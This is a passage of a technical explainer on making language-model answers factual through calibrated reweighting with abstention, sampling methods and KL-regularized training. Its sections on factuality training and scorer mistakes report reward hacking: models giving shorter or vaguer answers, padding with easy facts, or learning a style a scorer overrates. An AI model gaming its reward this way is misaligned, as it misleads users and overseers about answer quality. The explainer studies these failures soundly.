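At a cutoff of 0.5, the error rate falls from 50% to about 38%, but B comes up more often because it gains part of C's probability. Reweighting makes every accepted answer more likely, including the false ones, so the method depends heavily on a well-chosen cutoff.

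### What an accepted answer keeps

Reweighting whole answers leaves the text of each accepted answer as the model generated it. Each step keeps the steps it depends on, each pronoun still follows the name it refers to, and each caveat stays with the result it qualifies. The method needs no dependency graph, so errors in such a graph can't affect it. It also has no merging step, where a model could add an unchecked "therefore" after calibration.

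The answer is still only as coherent as the model made it, though. If a biography combines a swimmer's date of birth with a footballer's date of death, both claims may score well and the whole text may pass. Reweighting makes such a biography rarer only if the scorer detects the mix-up. Emmenegger and colleagues' scorer might detect it, because its input includes the earlier sentences.

Accepted answers keep their relative probabilities, so both the model's knowledge and its mistakes carry over. A false answer that passes keeps any advantage it had over a true one, and an answer that scores 0.71 gets the same weight as one that scores 0.99.

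Repairing an answer step by step gives a different distribution from reweighting whole answers. Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra half the time and by guessing a pattern the other half. Algebra always leads to a correct solution, and guessing does one time in five. The model therefore produces a correct algebra solution with probability 0.5 and a correct pattern solution with probability 0.1, so reweighting with a perfect scorer returns the algebra 83% of the time. A system that keeps the opening and redraws only the failed steps returns the algebra just half the time.

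Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe the same effect for a ban on the word "malaria". Reweighting makes the model less likely to begin a sentence by saying that mosquitoes raise the risk of something. A system that blocks only the word writes this opening as often as before and then has to finish the sentence another way. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning the whole distribution is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of all outputs that meet the condition.

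### The smallest change that excludes rejected answers

Many distributions produce only accepted answers. A system that always returned the same accepted text would be one. The reweighted distribution is the one that changes the base model least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new distribution q and a base model p, this is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same.

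Kim and colleagues' proof takes a few lines. Call the reweighted distribution g. For every accepted answer, g(y) = p(y)/Z, so p(y) = Z · g(y). Now let q be any distribution that produces only accepted answers. Substituting for p(y) gives

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (Z · g(y)) ) = KL(q‖g) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every q. The other term, KL(q‖g), is zero when q = g and positive otherwise. The reweighted distribution g is therefore the unique minimizer, and its divergence from the base model is −log Z.

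In the earlier example of two accepted answers with base probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, Z is 0.5, so the divergence is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Always returning the likelier answer has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.20. Both methods exclude every rejected answer, but the second also discards an accepted one. The minimum divergence grows as acceptance becomes rarer, reaching about 4.6 when only one sampled answer in 100 passes.

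The order of p and q matters because KL(p‖q) is infinite for any q that excludes an answer the model can give, so it cannot rank the candidates.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train models towards the same kind of target, which removes incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. They chose it because models trained by reinforcement learning often lose much of their diversity. They filter on correctness, while Emmenegger and colleagues filter on a fallible score. The proof holds in both cases, but with a score it shows only that g is the smallest change that yields answers the scorer accepts.

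### Adding an abstention

Z would be zero for a prompt with no acceptable answer, and a model may practically never write "I don't know" by itself. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore start from a mixture:

p_β(y|x) = (1−β) · p(y|x) + β · δ(y)

Here δ(y) is 1 if y is a fixed abstention and 0 otherwise. The mixture returns the abstention with probability β and an ordinary answer the rest of the time. The abstention always has a score of 1, so it passes every cutoff, and Z for the mixture is at least β.

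In the pens example with β = 0.1, the mixture gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.27, C 0.18 and the abstention 0.1. A perfect scorer accepts only A and the abstention, so Z = 0.55. After reweighting, A has a probability of 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Without the mixture, A had 100%, so the safeguard gives this user an abstention instead of a solution about 18% of the time. Deletion gave the full solution only 50% of the time.

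In general, if a share a of the model's ordinary answers pass, the system abstains with probability β / (β + (1−β)a).

| Ordinary answers that pass | Abstentions at β = 0.1 | Abstentions at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 10% | 1% |
| half | 18% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 50% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

The system abstains most often on prompts where few answers pass, and nobody has to mark those prompts as hard in advance. But it also abstains at least a fraction β of the time on the easiest prompts, where abstaining doesn't benefit the user.

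### When every answer contains an error

Suppose a model's biographies of some person always make ten claims, nine true and one false, and which one is false varies. With a perfect scorer, deletion always returns the nine true claims. Because no biography is free of errors, reweighting always abstains. Lowering the cutoff would only let through biographies with an error.

If each of the ten claims independently has a 10% chance of being false, the average biography still contains one error, but about 35% of the biographies contain none. With a perfect scorer and β = 0.1, reweighting returns a full, error-free biography 76% of the time. So the success of reweighting depends less on how many claims are false than on whether the errors cluster in some answers and leave others without any.

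Longer answers are less likely to be free of errors. If each biography made 25 such claims, about 7% of the biographies would have no errors, and reweighting would return one of these error-free biographies 39% of the time. A real scorer would do worse, because the product of the scores also falls as answers get longer.

### Estimating the error from ordinary samples

Choosing τ requires estimating the reweighted distribution's error rate at each possible cutoff. Emmenegger and colleagues do this with off-policy calibration, which estimates the behaviour of one distribution from samples of another. They draw every calibration answer from the base model and reuse those answers for all cutoffs, so they don't have to draw and check new ones for each cutoff or whenever the scorer changes.

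If Z were known, one answer per prompt would be enough. When Z = 0.5, the reweighted distribution produces each accepted answer twice as often as the mixture does, so an accepted answer should count twice and a rejected one not at all. But computing Z exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every accepted text the model could write. Weighting also makes the safety margin larger, because a single answer can count up to 1/β times and the proof has to allow for a new prompt with a false answer of that weight. At β = 0.1, the margin is ten times as large.

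The practical method draws M ordinary answers for each calibration prompt. Each answer gets a weight of (1−β)/M, and the abstention gets β without anybody having to sample it. The estimated error at a cutoff τ is

Ĥ(τ) = (weight of the false answers that pass) / (β + weight of all the answers that pass)

Suppose M = 4 and β = 0.1, so each answer has a weight of 0.225. The four answers score 0.9 (true), 0.8 (false), 0.6 (true) and 0.3 (false).

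| Cutoff | Scores that pass | Abstentions | Estimated error | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 10% | 0.450 / 1.000 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 13% | 0.225 / 0.775 = 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8 | 18% | 0.225 / 0.550 = 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 31% | 0 / 0.325 = 0 | 0 |

The error rises between 0.5 and 0.7 because the stricter cutoff removes a true answer, so the false answer at 0.8 makes up a larger share of those left. The last column, the upper envelope, corrects for such rises. For each cutoff, it gives the highest estimated error at that cutoff or any stricter one, so it never increases as the cutoff rises.

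Reweighting requires checking many answers per prompt, whereas deletion requires only one. Emmenegger and colleagues calibrated on 632 biography prompts with 20 answers each, 12,640 in total. They used GPT-5.4 for the labels, since human checkers would have been very expensive. The labels can be reused, however. Changing α requires no new work, and changing the scorer requires rescoring the answers but not rechecking them. Only a new generator requires new answers.

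### From the envelopes to a cutoff

Write H̄ᵢ(τ) for the upper envelope of calibration prompt i. With n calibration prompts, the method chooses the lowest τ for which

( H̄₁(τ) + … + H̄ₙ(τ) + 1 ) / (n+1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the new prompt. Nobody has checked its answers, so the rule assumes the worst possible error.

Suppose there are nine calibration prompts and α = 0.2. Six prompts have only true answers, and the other three each have the four scores in the table. Just above a cutoff of 0.3, each of those three has an unadjusted error of 0.29, so the formula would give (0.87 + 1)/10, or 0.19, which is low enough to accept that cutoff. With the envelopes, it gives (1.23 + 1)/10, or 0.22, which is too high. The result stays at 0.22 until the cutoff passes 0.8 and removes the false answer at that score. In this small example, the envelope makes the cutoff much stricter and increases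 abstentions on those three prompts from 13% to 31%.

In the proof, τ* is the cutoff one would choose to keep the average of all n+1 envelopes at or below α if someone had also checked the new prompt's answers.

1. The rule for τ* treats all n+1 prompts alike, and each is equally likely to be the new one. The new prompt's envelope at τ* is therefore at most α on average.
2. The real rule assumes the worst about the new prompt, so the cutoff it chooses is never lower than τ*.
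3. The envelope never rises with the cutoff, so the new prompt's envelope at the chosen cutoff is no higher than it was at τ*.
4. The error itself is never above the envelope, so it is also at most α on average.

Without the envelope, step 3 fails, because moving from τ* to a stricter cutoff could increase the error.

This argument belongs to conformal risk control, a general technique for keeping an average loss below a target. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard rule can fail arbitrarily badly if the loss sometimes rises with the cutoff. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse a counterexample in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. Every cutoff except the top one has the same true error, which is above the target, and chance affects each cutoff separately. With enough cutoffs, one looks safe by luck and the rule selects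 it.

If the true error is 30%, the target is 20% and there are 100 calibration prompts, their formula gives an expected error of about 18% with 100 unsafe cutoffs and 30% with 1,000. The error is lower with 100 because the rule often finds no cutoff that looks safe and falls back on the top one. Real cutoffs are less of a problem, since neighbouring ones accept nearly the same answers. Emmenegger and colleagues found that with a moderate number of answers per prompt the estimated error was already close to falling steadily, so they lost little by using the envelope.

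One could instead leave out the envelope and aim for a stricter target. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, with m candidate cutoffs, the expected error exceeds α by at most

√( log(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n · log(2m) ) )

provided that the prompts are independent draws from one source and the top cutoff is safe. With 632 prompts and 100 candidate cutoffs, this is about seven percentage points, so a user who wants a 10% error rate would have to aim for 3%. With 10,000 prompts, it is under two points. In Aldirawi and colleagues' own experiments, on labelling tasks and object detection in images, methods with an explicit margin controlled the error more stably than methods that force the loss to fall steadily. For a few hundred prompts and an estimate that is nearly steady anyway, the envelope still looks like the cheaper choice.

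Emmenegger and colleagues also considered fixed-sequence testing, which tests a preset list of cutoffs one after another. They would have had to choose a sensible list before knowing where a scorer's values would cluster. They would also have needed a new calibration set for each combination of scorer and cutoff.

### The error among answers that make a claim

Abstentions count as correct toward the target α. In the example with four answers, the estimated error at a cutoff of 0.7 is 0.41, but one of the two answers that pass is false, so a user who gets an answer faces an error rate of 50%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that users can see whether a system has abstained, so a limit on the error among the answers given is more useful to them.

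Angelopoulos derives such a limit for systems that classify an item or abstain. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the error rate among the answers given is at most α. Abstaining no longer offsets wrong answers, because its loss equals the target α.

This loss rises from 0 to α whenever a stricter cutoff turns a right answer into an abstention. Using an upper envelope does not fix this, because at the strictest cutoff the model abstains on every prompt, with a loss of α, so every envelope is at least α at all cutoffs. The extra 1 in the rule then always puts the average above the target. Angelopoulos instead measures how far the chosen cutoff moves when one calibration example is removed, and adds a margin for that movement. The margin should be small if the confidence scores rank the answers reasonably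 well.

A similar guarantee for reweighted sampling would need the same kind of argument. The theorems by Emmenegger and colleagues cover only the error rate over all outputs, including abstentions.

### What holds for 20 samples and what only in the limit

To answer a new prompt, the system draws M new answers from the base model, scores them, adds the abstention with weight β and discards everything below the cutoff. It then picks one of the remaining options at random according to their weights. The finite guarantee applies to this specific procedure. If the prompts are exchangeable, the expected error is at most α for any M, even M = 1.

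With a small M, however, this procedure approximates the reweighted distribution poorly. In the pens example with β = 0.1 and a perfect scorer, the user gets the full solution 45% of the time when M = 1, 63% when M = 2, and about 81% when M = 20, close to the 82% of the exact distribution. All of these meet the error target. A system that draws only one answer has to abstain when that answer is bad, because it has no other answer to use instead.

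For answers drawn from the exact reweighted distribution, Emmenegger and colleagues prove only that the expected error is at most α plus an amount that shrinks to zero as M grows. The proof uses sample estimates of two shares, the share of ordinary answers that pass and the share that pass and are false. Both estimates approach their true values at all cutoffs simultaneously. This is necessary because the method chooses its cutoff using the same kind of data, and it might otherwise choose one where the estimate was far off.

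The proof also shows why a small β causes trouble. For a single prompt, the gap between the estimated and the true error is at most

(1−β)/β × (error in the share that pass and are false) + ((1−β)/β)² × (error in the share that pass)

The two multipliers are 9 and 81 when β = 0.1, and 99 and 9,801 when β = 0.01. These are worst cases, and a slightly more careful step would remove the square. But an estimate from 20 answers can easily be off by 0.1, so even a multiplier of 9 is too large for the formula to be useful when M = 20.

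The trouble comes from prompts where few answers look acceptable. Suppose only one answer in 100 passes, and every answer that passes is false. A sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no passing answers, in which case the estimated error is zero.

| Abstention mass β | True error of the exact distribution | Average estimate from 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 18% |

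With β = 0.1, the exact distribution nearly always abstains on this prompt, so the missed answers have little effect. With β = 0.001, it almost never abstains, so a sampler that searches long enough will find and return one of the rare false answers, even though calibration showed little sign of this risk.

### Testing different values of β

Emmenegger and colleagues tested how well the limiting guarantee holds in practice, using biographies with 20 calibration answers per prompt and several values of β. At run time, they drew from the mixture until an answer passed or they reached 50 attempts. When a prompt reached that limit, they couldn't know what further attempts would have produced, so they tried two extremes. The pessimistic version returned an invented answer containing a single false claim with a perfect score, while the optimistic version abstained.

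With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the error rate stayed within the target and close to it, even in the pessimistic version. With smaller values of β, the pessimistic version exceeded strict targets because more prompts reached the limit. The optimistic version met the target for every value of β.

Each attempt returns the abstention with probability β, so the chance of 50 failures in a row is at most (1−β)⁵⁰. This bound is about 0.5% for β = 0.1 and nearly zero for β = 0.2, but 61% for β = 0.01. At 0.1 and 0.2, the system hardly ever used the fallback, so the test came close to sampling from the exact distribution and supports the guarantee at M = 20. At much smaller values, the result on hard prompts depends mainly on which fallback the researchers chose, so the test doesn't show whether the exact distribution would have missed the target.

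A smaller β also raises the calibrated cutoff. Abstentions count as correct, so having fewer of them raises the estimated error at every cutoff that still admits a false answer. In the example with four answers, the error at a cutoff of 0.7 rises from 0.41 to 0.49 when β falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Emmenegger and colleagues say that the stricter cutoff narrowed the shortfall in error-free texts among outputs that were not abstentions.

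The main experiments used β = 0.1. A system that abstains when it reaches its limit of attempts could use a smaller value, and it would still have met the target in this test. The smaller value would lead to fewer needless abstentions on easy questions. On hard questions, the limit on attempts would serve much of the purpose that β serves in the theory, but the proofs do not cover a sampler that stops after 50 attempts.

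## Drawing from the reweighted distribution, at run time or by training

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so a system needs an indirect way to draw from the reweighted distribution. The simplest is rejection sampling, in which the system draws an answer from the base model, scores it, and returns it if it passes or draws again if it fails. The outputs follow the reweighted distribution exactly. Since a share Z of the draws pass, each accepted answer takes 1/Z draws on average (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*).

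The table assumes a perfect scorer and claims that are each true with probability 0.9, independently of one another.

| Claims per answer | Answers with no false claim | Average draws needed | Draws for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3 | 7 |
| 25 | 7% | 14 | 41 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 580 |

A system can avoid some of this work by scoring claims as it writes them. The product of the scores never rises as an answer grows, so the system can abandon an attempt as soon as the product drops below the cutoff, without changing the resulting distribution. In the 50-claim case, the average attempt ends after about 10 claims, and the system writes about 1,900 claims for each accepted answer instead of 9,700.

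Mixing in an abstention also keeps the average number of attempts at or below ten when β = 0.1. But with 50 claims per answer, about 96% of the outputs would be abstentions.

### Failures that cluster on the same prompts

In the table, all prompts are equally hard. If failure rates were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of prompts with no success in 20 draws would be the average of f²⁰ over all failure rates f, which is 1/21, or about 5%. If every prompt had the average failure rate of 50%, only about one prompt in a million would have no success.

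After 100 draws, one prompt in 101 still has no good answer, and halving that share takes about twice as many draws. Without a limit or an abstention, the average number of draws is infinite because some prompts have failure rates close to 1. With β = 0.1, the average is about 2.6, and the system abstains 26% of the time.

Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, gives the general formula. If failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the share of prompts with k failures in a row is

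B(a+k, b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. For large k, this shrinks in proportion to 1/k^b. The even spread is the case a = b = 1.

Zhang measured the effect on a model that turns English sentences into formal graphs of their meaning. A program checked whether each graph was well formed, a much simpler test than checking whether a claim is true. After training on 600 examples, 55% of the model's outputs were invalid. Eight draws per sentence left 10.2% of sentences without a valid graph, whereas independent failures would have left less than 1%. With 9,057 training examples, 12% of outputs were invalid and eight draws left 0.4% of sentences without a valid graph, still more than 100,000 times the share expected from independent failures.

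Long sentences failed most often. The model trained on 600 examples also failed on all five sentences that the better-trained model could not solve. The beta formula, fitted to the first four draws, predicted the results for eight draws fairly well, but Zhang did not test it beyond that, so the 1-in-21 figure is illustrative rather than measured. Failures are likely to cluster on particular facts too, since a model that never learned someone's date of birth is unlikely to give it correctly on the fiftieth attempt.

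### Best-of-N selection

Many systems use best-of-N sampling, which draws a fixed number of answers, N, and returns the one with the highest score. This makes the amount of compute predictable. In the pens example, the imperfect scorer gave the correct answer A a score of 0.88 and the false answers B and C scores of 0.60 and 0.28. Best-of-N therefore returns A whenever A is drawn at least once, which happens 75% of the time with two draws and 97% with five.

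Without a cutoff, best-of-N always returns an answer, even if all N samples are false. It also draws from a different distribution than reweighting with a cutoff does. Suppose two acceptable answers are equally likely under the base model and score 0.95 and 0.90. Reweighting with a cutoff of 0.8 returns each equally often, while best-of-N returns the 0.95 answer more often, and almost always when N is large.

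The method can work very well with a strong scorer. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) had Llama-3-8B write five solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and scored them with a 72-billion-parameter model trained to judge mathematics. The top-scoring solution was correct 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% of the time in the worst of five difficulty groups. On TriviaQA, the top-scoring answer was correct only 73.4% of the time overall and 55.9% of the time in the worse of two groups.

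### Returning a set of answers

A system can also show the reader several answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrated the set of answers so that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability. Their system draws answers one at a time, discards any that score too low or closely repeat one already in the set, and stops once confidence in the whole set is high enough. They set the separate cutoffs for score, similarity and confidence with Learn-Then-Test, the procedure that Jiang and colleagues used for vaguer claims.

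If each draw has a 30% chance of being acceptable, nine independent draws contain at least one acceptable answer 96% of the time. In practice, the chance varies by prompt, so the system uses scores to decide when to stop drawing. Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with older models and at most 20 draws. The error rate stayed within the target on average. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets of answers less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted draws.

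The guarantee is weak for someone who needs a single answer. A set of five X-ray reports can contain four false ones and still count as a success, and the radiologist has to find the right one. Quach and colleagues also calibrated a second filter, which pools sentences from all the answers and keeps those that are each likely to be correct. This filter is a forerunner of claim deletion and can lose context in the same way.

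Ye and colleagues replaced the single score cutoff with one that depends on the prompt, using the same kind of quantile regression as Cherian and colleagues. Hard prompts get a looser cutoff, because the system must accept more answers to include a correct one. Deletion needs a stricter cutoff on hard prompts, because it must remove every false claim.

On GSM8K with a 95% target, the results were:

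| Method | Answers shown | Sets with a correct answer | Worst difficulty group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 4.73 | 95.1% | 79.9% |
| Cutoff depends on prompt | 2.35 | 94.8% | 88.5% |
| Top-scoring answer only | 1.00 | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The prompt-dependent cutoff is clearly better than the single one, which returns nearly all five answers. But returning just the top answer does better overall and only two points worse in the hardest group. Returning a set is more useful on TriviaQA, where the top answer is often wrong. With an 80% target there, the prompt-dependent method reached only 76.2%, probably because the tested version cuts the set off after its best-scoring answer, while the proof applies to the full set. A more cautious version that kept the full set reached 80.1%, with 1.72 answers per question.

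### Why filtering each word gives a different distribution

All these methods work only on complete answers. Blocking bad continuations while the model is writing seems to take less computation, and is common for code and other formal text. At each step, the system removes the tokens (words or word fragments) that would break a rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose a model writes a colour, green or red with equal probability, and then a fruit, apple or lime with equal probability. Every combination is allowed except "red lime".

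| Answer | Base model | Blocking word by word | Conditioning the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| green apple | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| green lime | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| red apple | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| red lime | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Both colours can start an acceptable answer, so the filter removes neither at the first step. After "red", the filter leaves only "apple", which receives all the probability. This makes "red apple" twice as likely as "green apple", although the base model gave them equal probability.

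The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that assigns equal probability to 32 strings of digits, 17 of which obey a grammar. Conditioning gives each valid string a probability of 1/17, but blocking invalid digits one by one gives the string 00000 a probability of 1/2.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that, to get the right distribution, a system must weight each possible next token by the chance that the model will go on to complete a valid answer. In the fruit example, that chance is 1 after "green" and 1/2 after "red", so the system should choose green two thirds of the time. For real text, computing this chance exactly would mean considering every possible continuation.

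The system can instead correct the distortion afterwards. Each time it blocks some tokens, it multiplies the answer's weight by the total probability of the tokens it allowed. "Red apple" gets a weight of 1/2 because the model had a 50% chance of choosing "apple" after "red", while the two green answers keep a weight of 1. Multiplying these weights by the probabilities under word-by-word blocking gives 1/4 for all three answers, and rescaling gives 1/3 each.

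### Copying promising partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo applies such corrections while the answers are still growing. The system writes several answers side by side, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each unfinished answer by a token, a line or a sentence.
2. It updates each answer's weight, using the score of the new text and the correction for any blocked tokens.
3. It draws a new group of the same size from the current one, in proportion to the weights. Strong partial answers usually receive several copies and weak ones tend to drop out. The weights then become equal again.

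Loula and colleagues run the third step only when the weights have become very uneven, because unnecessary copying reduces variety.

In the earlier case of 50 independent claims and a perfect scorer, suppose the system writes ten answers together and checks each claim as it appears. At each claim, an average of one answer in ten has an error, and the system replaces it with a copy of a correct partial answer. The system almost always finishes with error-free answers after writing about ten answers' worth of text, while rejection sampling needs 194 draws. But the finished answers may share much of their text, so they are not ten independent draws.

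Loula and colleagues also cite a general result about methods that weight samples only once they are complete. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the wanted distribution and the one that produces the samples. For reweighting with a pass-or-fail test, that divergence is −log Z, whose exponential is 1/Z, the average number of samples rejection sampling draws for each one it accepts. Scoring partial answers can avoid the need for this many samples, but only if errors show up before the end.

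Loula and colleagues built on a 2023 framework by Lew and colleagues and tested the method with ten particles on four tasks. Accuracy rose from 6% to 42% for formal descriptions of planning goals, from 21% to 41% for Python programs, and from 53% to 62% for database queries. The generated molecules' average score for how drug-like they were, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.13 to 0.58. Copying promising partial answers improved results on every task except database queries. On three tasks, the method did at least as well as weighting complete answers did with ten times as many particles.

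The scorers in these tests were programs with access to reliable information. One ran unfinished Python code on a test case, and another simulated a plan already known to be correct. No such program can check a sentence about an obscure composer. The correction for blocked tokens improved accuracy only modestly in these tasks. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion it corrects may be less severe in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

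Some tests, such as whether a story has a happy ending, apply only to a finished text. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a function to estimate, from a partial text, how well the finished text will do on such a test. This takes extra training, but it lets the sampler look ahead, which word-by-word filters can't do.

For factual answers, the claim scores could guide which partial texts are copied, and the calibrated cutoff could then be applied to the finished texts. The final weights would have to cancel the earlier scores, since all passing answers should count equally. Emmenegger and colleagues suggest combining their calibration with sequential Monte Carlo by adding a correctly weighted abstention to the particles. They drew complete answers, which they acknowledge becomes inefficient when high-scoring answers are rare, and they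 leave better samplers to future work.

Other systems search for a good answer without trying to sample from a particular distribution. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) checks partial answers for factual errors and redraws only the tokens that seem to cause them. With Llama-2-7B-chat, it reports gains of 15.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 11.2% on TriviaQA. The proofs for the reweighted distribution don't apply to systems like this.

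### Training the model towards the target

All the methods so far must be rerun for every prompt. Training can instead change the model so that a single ordinary sample comes from a distribution close to the reweighted one.

The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a reward r for each, and adjusts its parameters to earn more. A penalty keeps it close to the base model p. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

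(average reward under q) − λ · KL(q‖p)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

p*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(y,x)/λ) / Z(x)

which is a reweighted distribution with exp(r/λ) as the weight. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as the prior and this weight as the evidence.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. By the definition of p*, the reward equals λ · log(Z · p*/p). Substituting this into the quantity to be maximised gives

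λ · log Z − λ · KL(q‖p*)

As in the earlier proof for pass-or-fail reweighting, the first term is the same for every q, so the best choice is q = p*.

With a reward of 1 for an answer without false claims and 0 for any other answer, the choice of λ has these effects:

| λ | Advantage of an error-free answer | Error-free answers if the base rate is 50% | Error-free answers if the base rate is 1% |
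|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 99% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

As λ approaches zero, p* approaches the distribution with every false answer removed. At any other value, false answers are still possible and are still most common on the prompts where the base model did worst.

In practice, training only approximates p*. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training cannot adjust each prompt's distribution separately, and the model has to generalize from the training prompts to new ones. Choosing λ also does not guarantee an error rate. But a trained model can be the base model for either deletion or reweighting, if somebody checks a new set of calibration answers. If training has raised the share of good answers, later rejection sampling needs fewer draws.

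### Whether factuality training makes answers shorter

The reward for factual accuracy usually comes from splitting an answer into claims and checking each one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can earn more of this reward by giving less detail. It reports that in many earlier studies, models trained for a higher share of correct claims gave shorter, less detailed answers.

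Part of this effect comes from the target distribution itself. Suppose half of a model's answers have 5 claims and half have 20, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true. About 77% of the short answers and 36% of the long ones contain no false claims. If a perfect scorer removes every answer with a false claim, 68% of the remaining answers are short. This happens both with reweighted sampling at run time and with training.

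Training can also teach a model to make fewer claims, or to replace exact dates and numbers with vague statements that are easier to support. Either change can raise its reward even if the model cannot tell which of its claims are false. The penalty for moving away from the base model limits this drift. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes that penalty, and one part of its reward for long answers is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim. On that part alone, a model that always wrote the same safe sentence would score as well as one that wrote a full page without errors.

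Researchers have therefore added other rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two kinds of factuality training. To avoid very short answers, one rewards the number of supported claims and the relevance of the answer as well as accuracy. The other checks the answer against retrieved documents and gives a single pass-or-fail reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for readability and general quality but also penalises excessive length.

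A model rewarded for detail can pad its answer with easy facts that nobody asked for. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that such rewards remain open to inflation. A relevance score helps only as far as the judge can recognise padding. Evaluations of factuality training should therefore report the number and specificity of correct claims alongside the error rate, as with the vaguer statements of Jiang and colleagues.

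### Selecting the scorer's mistakes

Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding a false one that the scorer overrates. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct and score 0.90. Another 49% are false and score 0.30. The remaining 1% are false but score 0.99 because the scorer does not detect their errors.

| Answers drawn (N) | Error rate of best-of-N |
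|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

At first, extra draws help because they make it likely that at least one answer is correct. Beyond about six draws, they mostly increase the chance of drawing one of the overrated answers, which is always chosen over the others.

Reweighting with a cutoff of 0.8 accepts both the correct answers and the overrated ones, so its error rate is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, however many draws it makes. Above the cutoff, a score of 0.99 gives an answer no advantage over one that scores 0.90. If the cutoff rises to 0.95, only the overrated answers pass. As in the earlier case, the passing answers are then all false, and so rare that a sample of 20 usually contains none.

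Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a scorer to pick the best of many solutions. Accuracy rose as they sampled up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model's scores as the measure of quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they used the small models to select answers or to train the model writing them, the large model's scores first rose and then often fell. Neither experiment tested factual prose, where scorers are often weaker than in mathematics.

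Sequential Monte Carlo can make the mistake earlier. If a false opening sentence scores well, the system copies it, and every answer may soon begin with it. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) warns that a single misleading score could cause this, and it changes the copying step to preserve alternatives.

Using the model's own probabilities as the score can make false answers more common. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a line of work that raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales, which favours answers that were already likely. In the earlier example about the largest US city, the model gave the wrong answer, Los Angeles, 45% of the time. A power of 4 would raise that to about 77%.

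Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because the weight exp(r/λ) depends on an answer's reward and not on whether the answer is true. A smaller λ makes false answers that the scorer overrates more common, along with correct ones. Training may also be harder to monitor than best-of-N, since the model can learn a style that the scorer overrates and use it on every prompt.

### The lower bound for calibrated models

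A theoretical result helps explain why the distribution has to change at all. Adam Kalai, whose birthday the model in the opening example kept inventing, and Santosh Vempala proved it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Leaving out small statistical terms, the bound is

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration

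"Calibrated" here describes the base model. If texts are grouped by the probability the model gives them, a calibrated model produces texts from each group about as often as they occur in real text. This sense of the word is unrelated to conformal cutoffs.

The argument uses the Good–Turing estimate. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be unfamiliar. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to claims it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous plausible falsehoods, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

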